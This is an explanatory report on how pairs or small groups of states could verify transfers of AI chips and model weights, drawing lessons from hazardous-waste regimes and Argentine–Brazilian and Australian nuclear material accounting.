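# Verifying transfers of AI chips and model weights between two states or a small group of states

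## What has to be verified when chips or model weights cross a border

AI chips are specialised processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the system. "Compute" refers to both processing power and the chips that supply it. Both chips and weights have civilian and military uses, and some governments, especially the US government, already require licences to export the most powerful chips. But once chips or weights are abroad, the exporting state depends on the receiving state for much of what it can learn about them.

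A global treaty with its own inspectors could verify transfers of chips and model weights. In other fields of trade, two states (a bilateral arrangement) or a limited group that does not aim at universal membership (a plurilateral one) check sensitive shipments among themselves. Whether they could do the same for compute or weights is an open question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers a partial precedent. Its rules on trade in recoverable waste cover 38 members, including the United States, which is not a party to the Basel Convention, the global treaty on hazardous waste (OECD, 2024). The system is not wholly independent of that treaty, because the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Wastes* (2001) describes it as an arrangement under the Basel Convention and takes much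 of its waste lists from the convention.

Verification means using evidence to check that a party has done what it declared or promised. It comes in degrees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines it as anything that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

### From notice to inspection

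Suppose a firm in state A sells 1,000 AI chips to a data centre in state B, and the two governments have agreed to treat chips roughly as OECD countries treat hazardous waste.

The seller first sends notice of the planned shipment to the authorities of A, B and any state on the route. For chips, the notice would presumably give the model, serial numbers, buyer, address and intended use. Under the OECD procedure, B's authority acknowledges a complete notice within three working days, and all the authorities concerned then have thirty days to object. If none objects, they are treated as having consented for a year, and the shipment may go ahead.

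This is a mild form of prior consent, the rule that goods may leave only after the receiving state has agreed. The Basel Convention leaflet *Controlling transboundary movements of hazardous wastes* describes a stricter form, in which the importing state must answer in writing. Silence counts as consent only for a transit state that has waived written consent, and only after sixty days. If an authority is short of staff, its backlog lets shipments through under the OECD rule but holds them up under the Basel rule.

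A movement document then travels with the crates, and under the Basel rules each person who takes charge of them signs it. Within three days of delivery, the receiving plant returns a signed copy to the exporter and the authorities. Under the OECD rules, the plant also keeps the original for three years and later certifies that it has processed the waste. If no confirmation of disposal arrives, the Basel procedure requires the exporting authority to raise this with the importing authority. When a shipment cannot go ahead as agreed and the importing country offers no sound alternative, OECD members must let it return, normally within ninety days. Sending the goods on to another country requires a new notice, which also goes to the original exporting state. If the data centre in B wanted to sell 200 of its chips to a buyer in state C, A would again have thirty days to object.

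The steps of the OECD procedure up to the receipt fit chips quite well. The final certificate does not, because waste can no longer be misused once a plant has recycled it, whereas a chip goes on working for years. A chip agreement would therefore need inspection after delivery, which is not among the steps of the OECD procedure. An end-use check is a visit, before or after delivery, to confirm who has the goods, where they are and how they are being used. Material accounting goes further and compares what a site should hold, according to its records, with what inspectors physically find.

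### Approving the site in advance

A thirty-day wait for every consignment is a heavy burden in a fast trade. OECD countries have a lighter procedure, in which the importing country's authority decides in advance not to object to certain wastes going to a named plant. The authority gives the OECD secretariat the plant's name, address and technology, the types of waste and the period covered, and may revoke the approval at any time.

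Notices and movement documents are still required, but the importing state no longer decides on each shipment. The exporting and transit states normally have seven working days to object instead of thirty. One general notice can cover similar shipments for up to three years, compared with one year for an ordinary plant.

An authorised facility for AI chips would be a site or company that receives them under easier rules in return for inspection and reporting. State A could examine the data centre once, approve it, and let the 1,000 chips follow in ten consignments. The exporting state would probably want to approve the site itself. The United States had such a programme for foreign data centres until its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on dual-use goods, removed it in a rule effective 19 November 2026, according to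 Holland & Knight's law firm note *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Site approval reduces paperwork but concentrates the risk, because one mistaken approval covers every chip that follows.

### Five claims, and the trouble with the last

The procedure produces notices, consents and receipts. To judge how far it can rely on them, A has to assess five claims separately: that the goods left as declared, that they arrived, that they stayed there, that their holder uses them as agreed, and that nothing else moved undeclared.

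The exporting state can verify the departure on its own soil by opening the crates and checking the serial numbers against the notice. Its receipt for the arrival is signed by the buyer, who may have reason to lie, so an official's count is better evidence.

Showing that the chips stayed takes repeated visits. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chips, inspections that look for a random sample of them, and cameras where visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved. If someone has removed 50 of the 1,000 chips in the invented shipment, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the chance is about 46 per cent. Both figures assume that nobody can fake a serial number.

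Confirming that chips are where they should be does not show how they are being used. Diversion means moving controlled goods, or the use of them, to a person, place or purpose that nobody approved, so it can happen while the goods stay in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has a separate term in its safeguards glossary, misuse, for cases such as an operator secretly irradiating uranium in a declared reactor to make plutonium. To detect similar misuse of chips, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors rerun declared computing jobs to check the declarations. It would also require operators to switch off chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe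 six separate layers of checks, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, but concede that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

For all four of these claims, the inspector has a list of the 1,000 chips to look for. The fifth claim has no such list, and notification cannot supply one because smugglers do not report their shipments. The register would show no further transfers to B whether none had taken place or another 1,000 chips had gone there in unmarked boxes. Checking the declared shipments more carefully would not show A which had happened.

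For two decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear material at declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991 showed that this was not enough. From 1993, according to the glossary, the agency set out to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking declared uses of AI compute from showing that there are no undeclared uses, which includes showing that nobody has a hidden data centre.

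*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of chips into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail as the quantities get smaller.

One approach is to count chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The remaining 4.5 million would fill 4,500 shipments of 1,000 chips each, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them too. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. In a survey limited to large sites, Epoch AI identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the total.

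The other part of the task is to search the ground for undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1 megawatt and can use the same chillers as a hotel or a supermarket. The paper acknowledges that the satellite evidence for this comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, an undeclared shipment identical to the hypothetical one would be very hard to find once installed.

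An agreement between two states also leaves a gap, because A and B may account for every chip that travels between them while B buys more from C. A can check for undeclared chips on that one trade route or across all of B's territory, and only the broader check would show how much compute B has. States can choose not to attempt the broader check. The IAEA still applies some agreements that cover only listed items, and its stated objectives for these are to detect diversion and misuse, which doesn't include searching the country for undeclared material. A chip agreement on that model would be far easier to verify, but its value to A would depend on how many other chips B could get.

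### Chips, remote access and weights

Chips cross a border as physical shipments, but compute can also cross by remote access, when a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. Model weights cross as a file.

| Claim | Physical chips | Remote access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as declared | Count and serial numbers at export | Nothing leaves | Sender can identify the file, but keeps the original |
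| Arrived | Receipt, or a count on site | Nothing arrives | Receiver can confirm that it has a copy |
| Stayed | Repeated counts | Chips stay, whoever uses them | No further copy has left |
| Used as agreed | Checks on computing jobs | The same, plus the customer's identity | Checks on every machine that runs a copy |
| Nothing undeclared | Factory output gives a total to compare | Contracts and network records, if complete | No total, and a copy leaves no gap behind |

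Chips are the easiest case because they can be counted and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. A verifier who can monitor those factories at least knows how many chips there are to find.

Verifying the first three claims does not show who is using the chips remotely. The data centre in B may hold all 1,000 chips, pass every count, and rent them to a company to which A would never have sold any. BIS (2026) said it issued its November rule because customers could get round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12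 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the invented shipment would exceed it if such a company rented the whole site. The licence requirement can also arise after delivery, when a data centre changes its customers. Inspectors would then need customer files and ownership records, because counting serial numbers would not reveal the change.

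Weights are even harder to verify. Material accounting works because an object moved to one place is missing from another. After a transfer of weights, the sender still has the original, the receiver has a copy, and either can make more copies without anything going missing. Verifying that weights stayed where they were sent therefore means verifying that no further copy left, which is a negative claim like the fifth. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. This would check the data centre rather than the weights themselves, and it would help only if no copy had escaped beforehand.

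### Evidence from other goods

Much of the evidence on whether small groups of states can verify these transfers comes from other trades. Records and audits of older regimes for hazardous waste, nuclear material and supercomputers can show whether officials sent the receipts and made the visits year after year. The rules now in force for AI chips show what governments demand of firms, which may differ from what firms do. The movement of chips through Singapore and Malaysia is a current case, but only discovered diversions leave a public trace. Engineers can measure how well a method counts or locates chips under test conditions. Design studies describe what states might agree to, often on generous assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

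Verification that works for one good may depend on features that another lacks. Nuclear material gives off radiation, which can help in finding it. Scher and Thiergart observe that a lost or stolen AI chip would be hard to find because it has no notable physical attributes and, from a distance, looks like any other computer part.

Prior consent for hazardous waste lets the importing state refuse something it may not want, so that state has its own reason to read the notices and chase missing papers. With AI chips, the importing state usually wants the goods, and the exporting state worries about where they will end up. A therefore learns very little from B's consent to the 1,000 chips, which is easy to get. If B's government would itself gain from a diversion, a receipt that passes through that government is weak evidence, even if it arrives promptly.

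## The record of hazardous waste regimes between neighbouring states

The United States and Canada signed an agreement on cross-border shipments of hazardous waste in October 1986, and it took effect that November. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, and it creates no joint inspectorate. The United States signed a similar agreement with Mexico two weeks after signing the Canadian one, and OECD members have used a common procedure since 1992. These arrangements have run long enough for auditors to compare the paperwork with the waste that moved.

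### The agreement between the United States and Canada

If an American chemical firm wants to send used solvent to a treatment plant in Ontario, it applies to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which notifies Canada's environment department. Under the consolidated text in the Government of Canada's *Transboundary movement of hazardous waste agreement*, the notice must name the exporter, the transporters and the receiving plant, describe the waste and its containers, and give the point of entry and the method of treatment or disposal. It must also estimate the total quantity and how often shipments will run. One notice can cover twelve months of shipments, so Canada often gives consent based on these estimates.

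The Canadian department acknowledges the notice at once and passes it to the province where the plant stands, as the Government of Canada's *Canada-US agreement on waste* explains. Canada then has thirty days to consent, set conditions or object. If it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection, and the waste may be shipped as long as the importer obeys Canadian law. Canada can later withdraw its consent for good cause. A transit country gets seven days' notice but has no set procedure for consenting.

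EPA is stricter in practice. In 2012 it told the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC), a body that Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their free trade agreement, that it does not treat silence as consent. The CEC's *Hazardous Trade?* (2013) reports that EPA waits for Canada's written consent before it clears the exporter. An exporting state that controls the licence can do the same under any agreement, even one that counts silence as consent.

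The agreement covers much less of what happens after the waste leaves. It requires no certificate of arrival or disposal, and the two governments promise only to cooperate so that shipments meet both countries' rules on manifests (the North American term for movement documents). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Does Not Effectively Control or Monitor Imports of Hazardous Waste* (2015) describes the American rules. The receiving plant confirms receipt to the firm that produced the waste, and that firm must alert the authorities if no confirmation comes. For waste entering the United States, the plant must also send EPA the completed manifest within thirty days, with EPA's consent letter or an explanation of why there is none. Private firms therefore provide the proof of arrival, and neither government has to confirm arrival to the other.

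The two governments also agree to cooperate in spot checks, and each must take back any shipment that the other returns.

### The arrangement with Mexico

The La Paz Agreement of 1983 covers the environment along the US–Mexican border, and its Annex III deals with hazardous waste. As signed in 1986, before a later amendment, the annex required the exporting country to send notice at least 45 days before the planned export, with a copy through diplomatic channels. The importing country had 45 days to answer from the date it acknowledged the notice. The annex has no clause on what happens if the importing country doesn't answer, and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) interprets this to mean that silence is not consent.

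Annex III also goes further than the Canadian agreement on what happens after delivery. The two governments agree to help each other enforce their laws as far as practicable, which may include arranging visits to treatment and disposal sites. These visits are the closest either agreement comes to an end-use check, but neither side gains a right to inspect. If a shipment breaks the rules or causes damage, the exporting country must take what legal action it can to make those responsible bring the waste back, repair the damage and pay compensation. The two sides must meet at least every two years to review how well the annex is working.

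The rules are looser for one large stream of waste. Many factories in Mexico import raw materials temporarily, process them and export the product. Under the annex, their waste goes back to the country that supplied the materials. The Inspector General's auditors noted that waste from US-owned factories of this kind can enter the United States without notice or consent. The exemption makes sense for waste that is being returned, but it means that a shipment with no consent letter may be legal, and an official has to read another document to find out. Governments might want a similar exemption for AI servers returned to the manufacturer for repair, which would create the same ambiguity.

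### Agreements with a state outside the treaty

Canada and Mexico are parties to the Basel Convention, but the United States is not. The convention bars its parties from trading hazardous waste with non-parties unless a separate agreement covers the trade. Article 11 allows two or more states to make such agreements, provided the agreements do not weaken the environmentally sound management that the convention requires.

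Canada relies on this article for its trade with the United States. The two countries amended their agreement in 1992 to cover household waste and the residues from burning it, which made the agreement consistent with the convention's list, according to the Canadian government's page on the *Canada-U.S.A Agreement on the Transboundary Movement of Hazardous Waste*. The OECD system also rests on Article 11. The United States has bilateral waste agreements with Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines as well, according to EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste*. A state can thus stay outside the global treaty and still accept most of its procedure through agreements with individual partners or groups.

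The condition in Article 11 leaves room for dispute. In October 2020 Canada and the United States agreed that non-hazardous scrap, including plastic, could cross their border without prior notice and consent. Basel parties had already agreed to tighter controls on plastic waste from January 2021. In *Greens say U.S.-Canada plastic shipping violates treaty*, an article republished by the campaign group Basel Action Network, activists argued that Canada would be breaking the convention. A side agreement can extend a treaty's controls to a state outside the treaty, but a party can also use one to avoid those controls.

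There is no global treaty on AI chips that a small group of chip-trading states could undercut or borrow from. The group would have to write its own classification or adopt its largest exporter's.

### How a plant gains and loses the fast route

The OECD system divides waste into two lists. Waste on the green list moves under ordinary commercial controls, while waste on the amber list needs notice and consent. A member country may put a green waste under amber controls, or treat an amber waste as green if its own tests find none of the listed hazards. Two members can therefore classify the same cargo differently without either breaking the rules.

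The shorter waiting time and three-year notices apply to recovery facilities that the OECD calls pre-consented. A plant gets this status from its domestic regulator. In Australia, for example, it needs approval under a specific national regulation, according to the Australian Government's *Hazardous Waste (Regulation of Exports and Imports) (OECD Decision) Amendment Regulations 2004*. The OECD decision requires every recovery plant to handle waste in an environmentally sound way under its national law. It sets no further common test for pre-consent, and other members do not vote on whether a plant receives it.

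The home authority can revoke a plant's status without showing a breach. An exporting state that loses confidence in the plant cannot revoke the status, but it can still object to each new notice and cancel a general notice it has already accepted. It usually has seven working days to object, or up to thirty days in exceptional cases where its own law requires more information from the exporter. The fast route thus shortens the exporting state's review but keeps its veto. This is a sensible division of powers to copy for data centres.

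The OECD rules for intermediate sites may be even more useful for chips, which often pass through distributors and server assemblers. Some waste plants only store or exchange waste before another plant recovers it, and the notice must name both plants. When the second plant is in the same country, the first must obtain a certificate from it within a year of delivery and send it to both governments. An arrangement for chips that stopped tracking them at the distributor's warehouse would miss the stage where diversion is easiest.

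States do not always carry out the steps they have agreed to. The United States supported the original OECD decision of 1992 and undertook to follow it (Federal Register, 1996). In 2013 the CEC found that the country still did not require a manifest for international shipments of spent lead-acid batteries, or a certificate of recovery from the foreign recycler. EPA had exempted batteries from manifests to encourage recycling. For imports, the US rules in force in 2015 required certificates from plants recycling waste from most other OECD members, but not from those recycling waste from Canada and Mexico, which supplied almost 90 per cent of US hazardous waste imports.

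### What auditors found in the files

The Inspector General's review covers waste coming into the United States. Between April 2014 and January 2015, auditors interviewed officials and compared the notices, the manifests that plants had returned, and the hazardous waste reports that plants must file every two years.

EPA handled more than 700 notices a year, covering over 7,000 waste streams. The quantities exporters expected to ship were orders of magnitude larger than the quantities plants reported receiving. The auditors thought exporters asked for too much because it cost them nothing and saved them from applying again. Missing shipment reports may also explain some of the difference.

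The other two sets of records, the manifests and the plants' own reports, should have matched. For 2009, the manifests that reached EPA's import office covered less than half of the imported waste that the plants reported. The office had compiled figures only for Canada and Mexico, but other countries supply too little to explain the gap. For 2011, the auditors found 35 plants that reported imports without sending manifests, and 23 that sent manifests without reporting imports. EPA had not known about either group because nobody there routinely compared the two sets of records.

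The auditors also read 211 manifests from 2011 and 2012 and found that 59 per cent came without a consent letter or other acceptable document. This is not a reliable rate for all imports, because the manifests came from 23 files out of more than 1,000, and the auditors describe the sample as non-statistical in their account of the method, though they call it random elsewhere. A missing letter also does not prove that a shipment lacked consent. But some of the manifests showed more specific faults, such as waste that arrived outside the period of consent, the wrong producer's name, or a journey of more than two months inside the United States.

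Even a correct consent letter was often of limited use, because it did not describe the waste in enough detail to compare it with the delivery. More than half of the letters the auditors reviewed had gone to plants with no permit for hazardous waste. EPA's regional staff said that this waste was either not hazardous or going for recycling, so EPA should have issued a different kind of reply. If they were right, the mistake did not harm the environment, but it would have misled anyone using the letters as evidence.

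EPA's managers put much of the blame on the law. The waste statute gave the agency no explicit power to stop a shipment at the border for lack of consent, and customs officers did not check for consent. EPA could complain to the exporting government, or ask customs to order the goods back to the port within thirty days of entry. The auditors accepted that this was a gap, but pointed out that EPA had not used its existing powers. It had never penalised plants for failing to return manifests, although it could have. Managers said imports took up less than 10 per cent of the responsible staff's time. EPA eventually agreed to all the auditors' recommendations.

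The CEC's study of spent lead-acid batteries covered trade in the other direction. It used records from the environmental agencies of all three countries and from the US Census Bureau, which compiles customs data, for various years between 2002 and 2011. EPA held exporters' annual reports on paper, so someone had to type thousands of entries into a database before the records could be compared. Four official records of exports to Mexico in 2011 gave substantially different figures.

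| Record of US battery exports to Mexico, 2011 (million kg) | Ciénega plant | García plant | All plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, from exporters' reports | 168.9 | 119.9 | 389.5 |
| Mexico's environmental enforcement agency | 72.3 | 203.3 | 387.8 |
| Mexico's environment ministry | 77.5 | 82.2 | 225.0 |
| US Census Bureau, from customs data | no figure | no figure | 342.2 |

EPA's total exceeds the customs total by 47.4 million kilograms, or about 14 per cent. The CEC concluded that exporters had probably used the wrong customs codes. It looked for the missing batteries under two other codes for lead scrap and found less than 1 million kilograms. The ministry's low figure may come from counting shipments by the year of their permit.

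The plant-level figures are more troubling for a system that relies on approved sites. The national totals from EPA and the Mexican enforcement agency agree to within half a per cent, but their figures for each of the two largest plants differ by more than 80 million kilograms. An inspector who compared only the national totals would have missed this. One company owned both plants, so the most likely explanation is that one record lists some batteries under the wrong plant.

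The CEC also found customs records of battery exports to 47 countries for which EPA had no consent on file. This may be its most serious finding, because such exports would break US law, but the quantities were small. All destinations outside the four largest accounted for 2.2 million kilograms in the customs data, about half a per cent of the total. The discrepancy was much bigger for South Korea, for which EPA did have consent on file. EPA's records showed 72.3 million kilograms going there, while the customs data showed 1.2 million. The regulators did not know the scale of the customs coding and missing-consent problems until the CEC's researchers compared the records.

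All these comparisons concern waste that appeared in at least one official record. Finding waste that appears in none requires opening containers. Ten months after Canada's Auditor General examined the country's controls in 1997, Brian Emmett, the environment commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that there was little chance of detecting illegal waste at border points. He said officials at the ports of Montreal and Vancouver inspected virtually no incoming containers for it. Canadian environment and border officers have since run joint operations, which in autumn 2025 stopped 59 containers with more than a million kilograms of waste before export, according to the Canadian Society of Customs Brokers' *Canada prevents illegal export of over one million kilograms of waste*. Such inspections clearly find illegal waste, but a count of seizures does not measure how much got through.

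### Electronic notices

The three North American governments were slow to replace paper. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Crossing the Border* recounts that their ministers on the commission's council ordered a pilot project for electronic notices between Canada and the United States in 2002 and 2003. In 2012, the agencies began to exchange notices and consents electronically instead of by mail, fax and cable.

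This speeds up the steps before shipment but does not show whether the waste arrived. The CEC recommended three further steps: a manifest for every international battery shipment, a certificate from the recycler, and a yearly exchange of data between environmental and border agencies. By 2015 EPA was drafting a rule under which firms could file all import and export documents electronically, and export data would be checked automatically before the goods left. US customs was building a shared system that would let officers see whether another agency had cleared a shipment and detain it if not. EPA intended to use that system mainly for exports because it believed it lacked authority over imports. The auditors disagreed and argued that the system could at least identify imports that lacked consent.

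For chips, the check before departure is the part of these regimes worth copying. A customs system could compare each serial number with the approved notice and hold any crate that did not match. The states would first need to establish the legal power to hold crates, because software cannot substitute for it.

### Which failures would carry over to chips

The poor record of waste regimes might seem to have little bearing on chips, because the incentives differ. A waste exporter wants to get rid of the goods and may not care where they end up, while a chip buyer has paid a high price and wants to keep what it bought.

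Spent batteries are a useful test of this because they are hazardous waste that buyers want. Smelters compete for the lead, and the CEC heard that smaller Mexican plants could not get enough batteries at a profitable price. Recycling rates in North America were close to 100 per cent, yet the battery records disagreed by tens of millions of kilograms. The mismatches came from different codes, different reporting dates and agencies that did not compare their data. These problems do not depend on whether the buyer wants the goods, so chip records could go wrong in the same way.

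Material accounting would be much easier for chips than for a tank of solvent if both governments recorded serial numbers. Waste is recorded by weight and can be mixed, and under the OECD rules whoever mixes two loads becomes the producer of a new waste. A chip keeps its serial number, so the governments could find the exact items on which they disagreed.

The plants that failed to send manifests to EPA had already received the waste and faced no penalty for leaving out the form, so late and missing paperwork has little to do with the exporter's wish to be rid of waste. A data centre that has its chips would be in the same position. The remedy is to give the firm a reason to send the paperwork, for example by holding back the next consignment until the receipt for the last one arrives. This should work better on a chip buyer who wants another consignment than on a waste exporter, who can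 look for another outlet.

Misclassification can be careless or deliberate. The exporters who used the wrong customs code for batteries sent to Mexico had apparently reported the same batteries to EPA, so they were hardly hiding them from the waste regulator. That looks like carelessness, which could happen with any goods. By contrast, the Inspector General's auditors describe an importer who tried to bring in partly empty containers of discarded, illegal pesticide under the pesticide law rather than the waste law. EPA's pesticide staff repeatedly refused entry, but a shipment ended up at a plant in Alabama. The importer wanted to escape a control, and chip smugglers have the same motive, with much more money at stake per crate.

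Notices that overstate quantities might be more dangerous for chips than for waste. When a waste exporter gets consent for far more than it ships, the rest of the allowance mostly goes unused. A chip buyer that needs 300 chips but has consent for 1,000 could use that consent to import 700 more, and may have customers for them. A chip agreement should therefore tie consent to identified chips or to a contract, and penalise buyers that request more than they need.

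The duty to take goods back depends on the incentive more than any other remedy does. Both American agreements rely on it, and it suits waste because the importing country wants the shipment gone. With chips, the exporting country would gladly take them back but the holder would refuse to give them up, so a duty on the exporter to readmit them would be worthless. The importing government would have to promise to seize the chips, possibly from one of its own favoured companies, and hand them over. Neither waste agreement contains such a promise.

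Weak enforcement by the importing state is harder to excuse, because EPA was responsible for protecting Americans from the waste it admitted and still left the manifests largely unread. Domestic inspections fell short too. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that inspections of large American producers of hazardous waste fell 20 per cent below quota from 2020 to 2024. If an agency with that much reason to check does not find the staff, a government that wants AI chips is unlikely to do better merely because it has signed an agreement. The exporting state would therefore have to read the returns itself and fund the staff to do so.

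## The record of nuclear accounting between pairs of states

Argentina and Brazil have had the right to inspect each other's nuclear sites since December 1991, whereas neither of the American waste agreements gives one government's officials the right to inspect plants in the other country. Argentina and Brazil inspect through a small joint body, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which carried out more than a hundred inspections in each of the last two years on record. Countries that sell nuclear material, such as Australia and the United States, instead attach conditions to what they sell and try to keep records of where it has gone.

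### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil had military governments and were working on uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The machines that enrich uranium slightly for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for bombs, so each government had reason to wonder what the other was doing. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history of the origins of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), traces the agency to a rapprochement between the former adversaries that began in that decade. The civilian presidents who followed the military governments toured each other's enrichment sites several years before any inspector did.

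The two governments signed their agreement on 18 July 1991, and it entered into force on 12 December, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Marzo (2025), the agency's secretary, sees both congresses' quick approval as a sign of strong political support. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, whether or not it crosses the border. It therefore avoids the gap that an agreement covering only one trade route would leave.

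Both countries follow one set of rules, the Common System of Accounting and Control. Plants keep records of their material, the agency receives accounting reports, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. Each country nominates inspectors from its nuclear industry, and the agency calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. In 2024 it used 27 of the 53 Brazilians on its list and 28 of the 47 Argentines.

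Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and supply six of its twelve professional staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian swap the posts of secretary and deputy each year. ABACC argues that inspectors from industry do the job better because they know the plants. But these inspectors also know that their own employer may be inspected next, which could tempt them to be lenient, though the old rivalry between the two countries gives some protection against this.

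| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of a plant's whole physical stock | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The first three rows add up to 112 inspections. Brazil accounted for more than two-thirds of the inspector-days, partly because workers at its Angra 2 power station moved spent fuel into dry storage from April to September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections and 75 facilities under safeguards, the nuclear term for this kind of accounting and inspection.

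The agency found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the agreement. This finding comes from a body that the two countries own, but more checking went into it than in the waste regimes, where nobody routinely read the returns.

### The four-party agreement and the dispute at Resende

In December 1991, the month the bilateral agreement took effect, the two governments and ABACC signed a second agreement with the IAEA. It entered into force in March 1994. Under this agreement, the IAEA applies its own safeguards in both countries and reaches its own conclusions, but it coordinates with ABACC to avoid duplicating work. The two agencies inspect together and share cameras, seals and measuring equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the time of the 2024 report.

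The arrangement came under strain in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put panels in front of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and said it was protecting a valuable design. The IAEA wanted a clear view of the equipment. Late that year the two sides reached a compromise: inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges stayed largely hidden. ABACC's chronology also records the approval of a safeguards approach for the plant.

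The compromise was workable because an inspector does not need to know how a centrifuge is built to measure the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. Seeing the pipes helps inspectors rule out hidden connections for feeding in undeclared uranium or drawing off a more enriched product. They can also wipe dust from surfaces and have a laboratory check it for particles of highly enriched uranium. ABACC took 56 such environmental samples in 2024. An operator of AI chips might similarly claim that its customers' computing jobs are secret, but that claim would be harder to settle, because inspectors can learn much less about what happened inside a data centre from what enters and leaves it.

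### Telling a loss from a measurement error

Material accounting at a nuclear plant comes down to one calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical factory makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Measured in kilograms of uranium-235, it starts the year with 1,000, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 1,050 in stock at the end. According to its records it should have 1,100, so 50 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", which for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb after further enrichment.

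A gap of 50 kilograms can appear even if nobody took anything, because scales drift, powder sticks inside pipes, and a small sample may not represent a whole drum. Suppose the opening and closing stock counts each have a standard error of 5 kilograms, the totals for receipts and shipments each have a standard error of 20 kilograms, and the errors are independent. The combined standard error is the square root of 5² + 20² + 20² + 5², or about 29 kilograms. A factory from which nothing was taken would then show a gap of 50 kilograms or more in about 4 per cent of years.

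If the inspector raises the alarm only when the gap exceeds two standard errors, about 58 kilograms, this one passes. The same rule would detect a real loss of 75 kilograms about 72 per cent of the time. If the factory doubled its receipts and shipments and measured them with the same relative precision, the alarm threshold would rise to 114 kilograms, and the chance of detecting that loss would fall to about 25 per cent. A large plant's accounts can therefore be properly kept and still be too imprecise to rule out the loss of enough material for a bomb.

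Random errors tend to cancel over several years, while repeated thefts add up. But a scale that always reads slightly wrong can produce the same steady gap as repeated theft, so inspectors bring their own instruments. In 2024 ABACC's teams made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment, collected 49 samples for laboratory analysis, and applied 1,265 seals. Material behind an intact seal does not need measuring again.

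Chips come in whole units, so a full count of them has no measurement error. A gap of 50 chips in a register means either chips are missing or somebody made a mistake in the records.

### Obligations that follow the material

Argentina and Brazil each have plants that the other wants to check, but a uranium exporter and its customer are in different positions. The exporter wants to know that its uranium will stay in peaceful use after several companies in several countries have processed it. It usually relies on a bilateral cooperation agreement that attaches obligations to the material wherever it goes. The customer may need the exporter's consent to enrich the uranium beyond a certain level, to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, or to re-export it.

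Australia has followed a policy of this kind since 1977, according to *Australia's Uranium Export policy*, from its foreign and trade ministry (DFAT). It has 25 agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's nuclear material export obligations*. The country's safeguards office, ASNO, keeps the accounts. Its 2023–24 annual report describes the uranium's route from the mine through plants in North America, Europe and Asia that turn the ore concentrate into a gas, enrich it and make it into fuel rods. In 2023 Australia supplied 5,338 tonnes of concentrate, about 40 per cent to the United States, 38 per cent to Canada and the rest to Europe.

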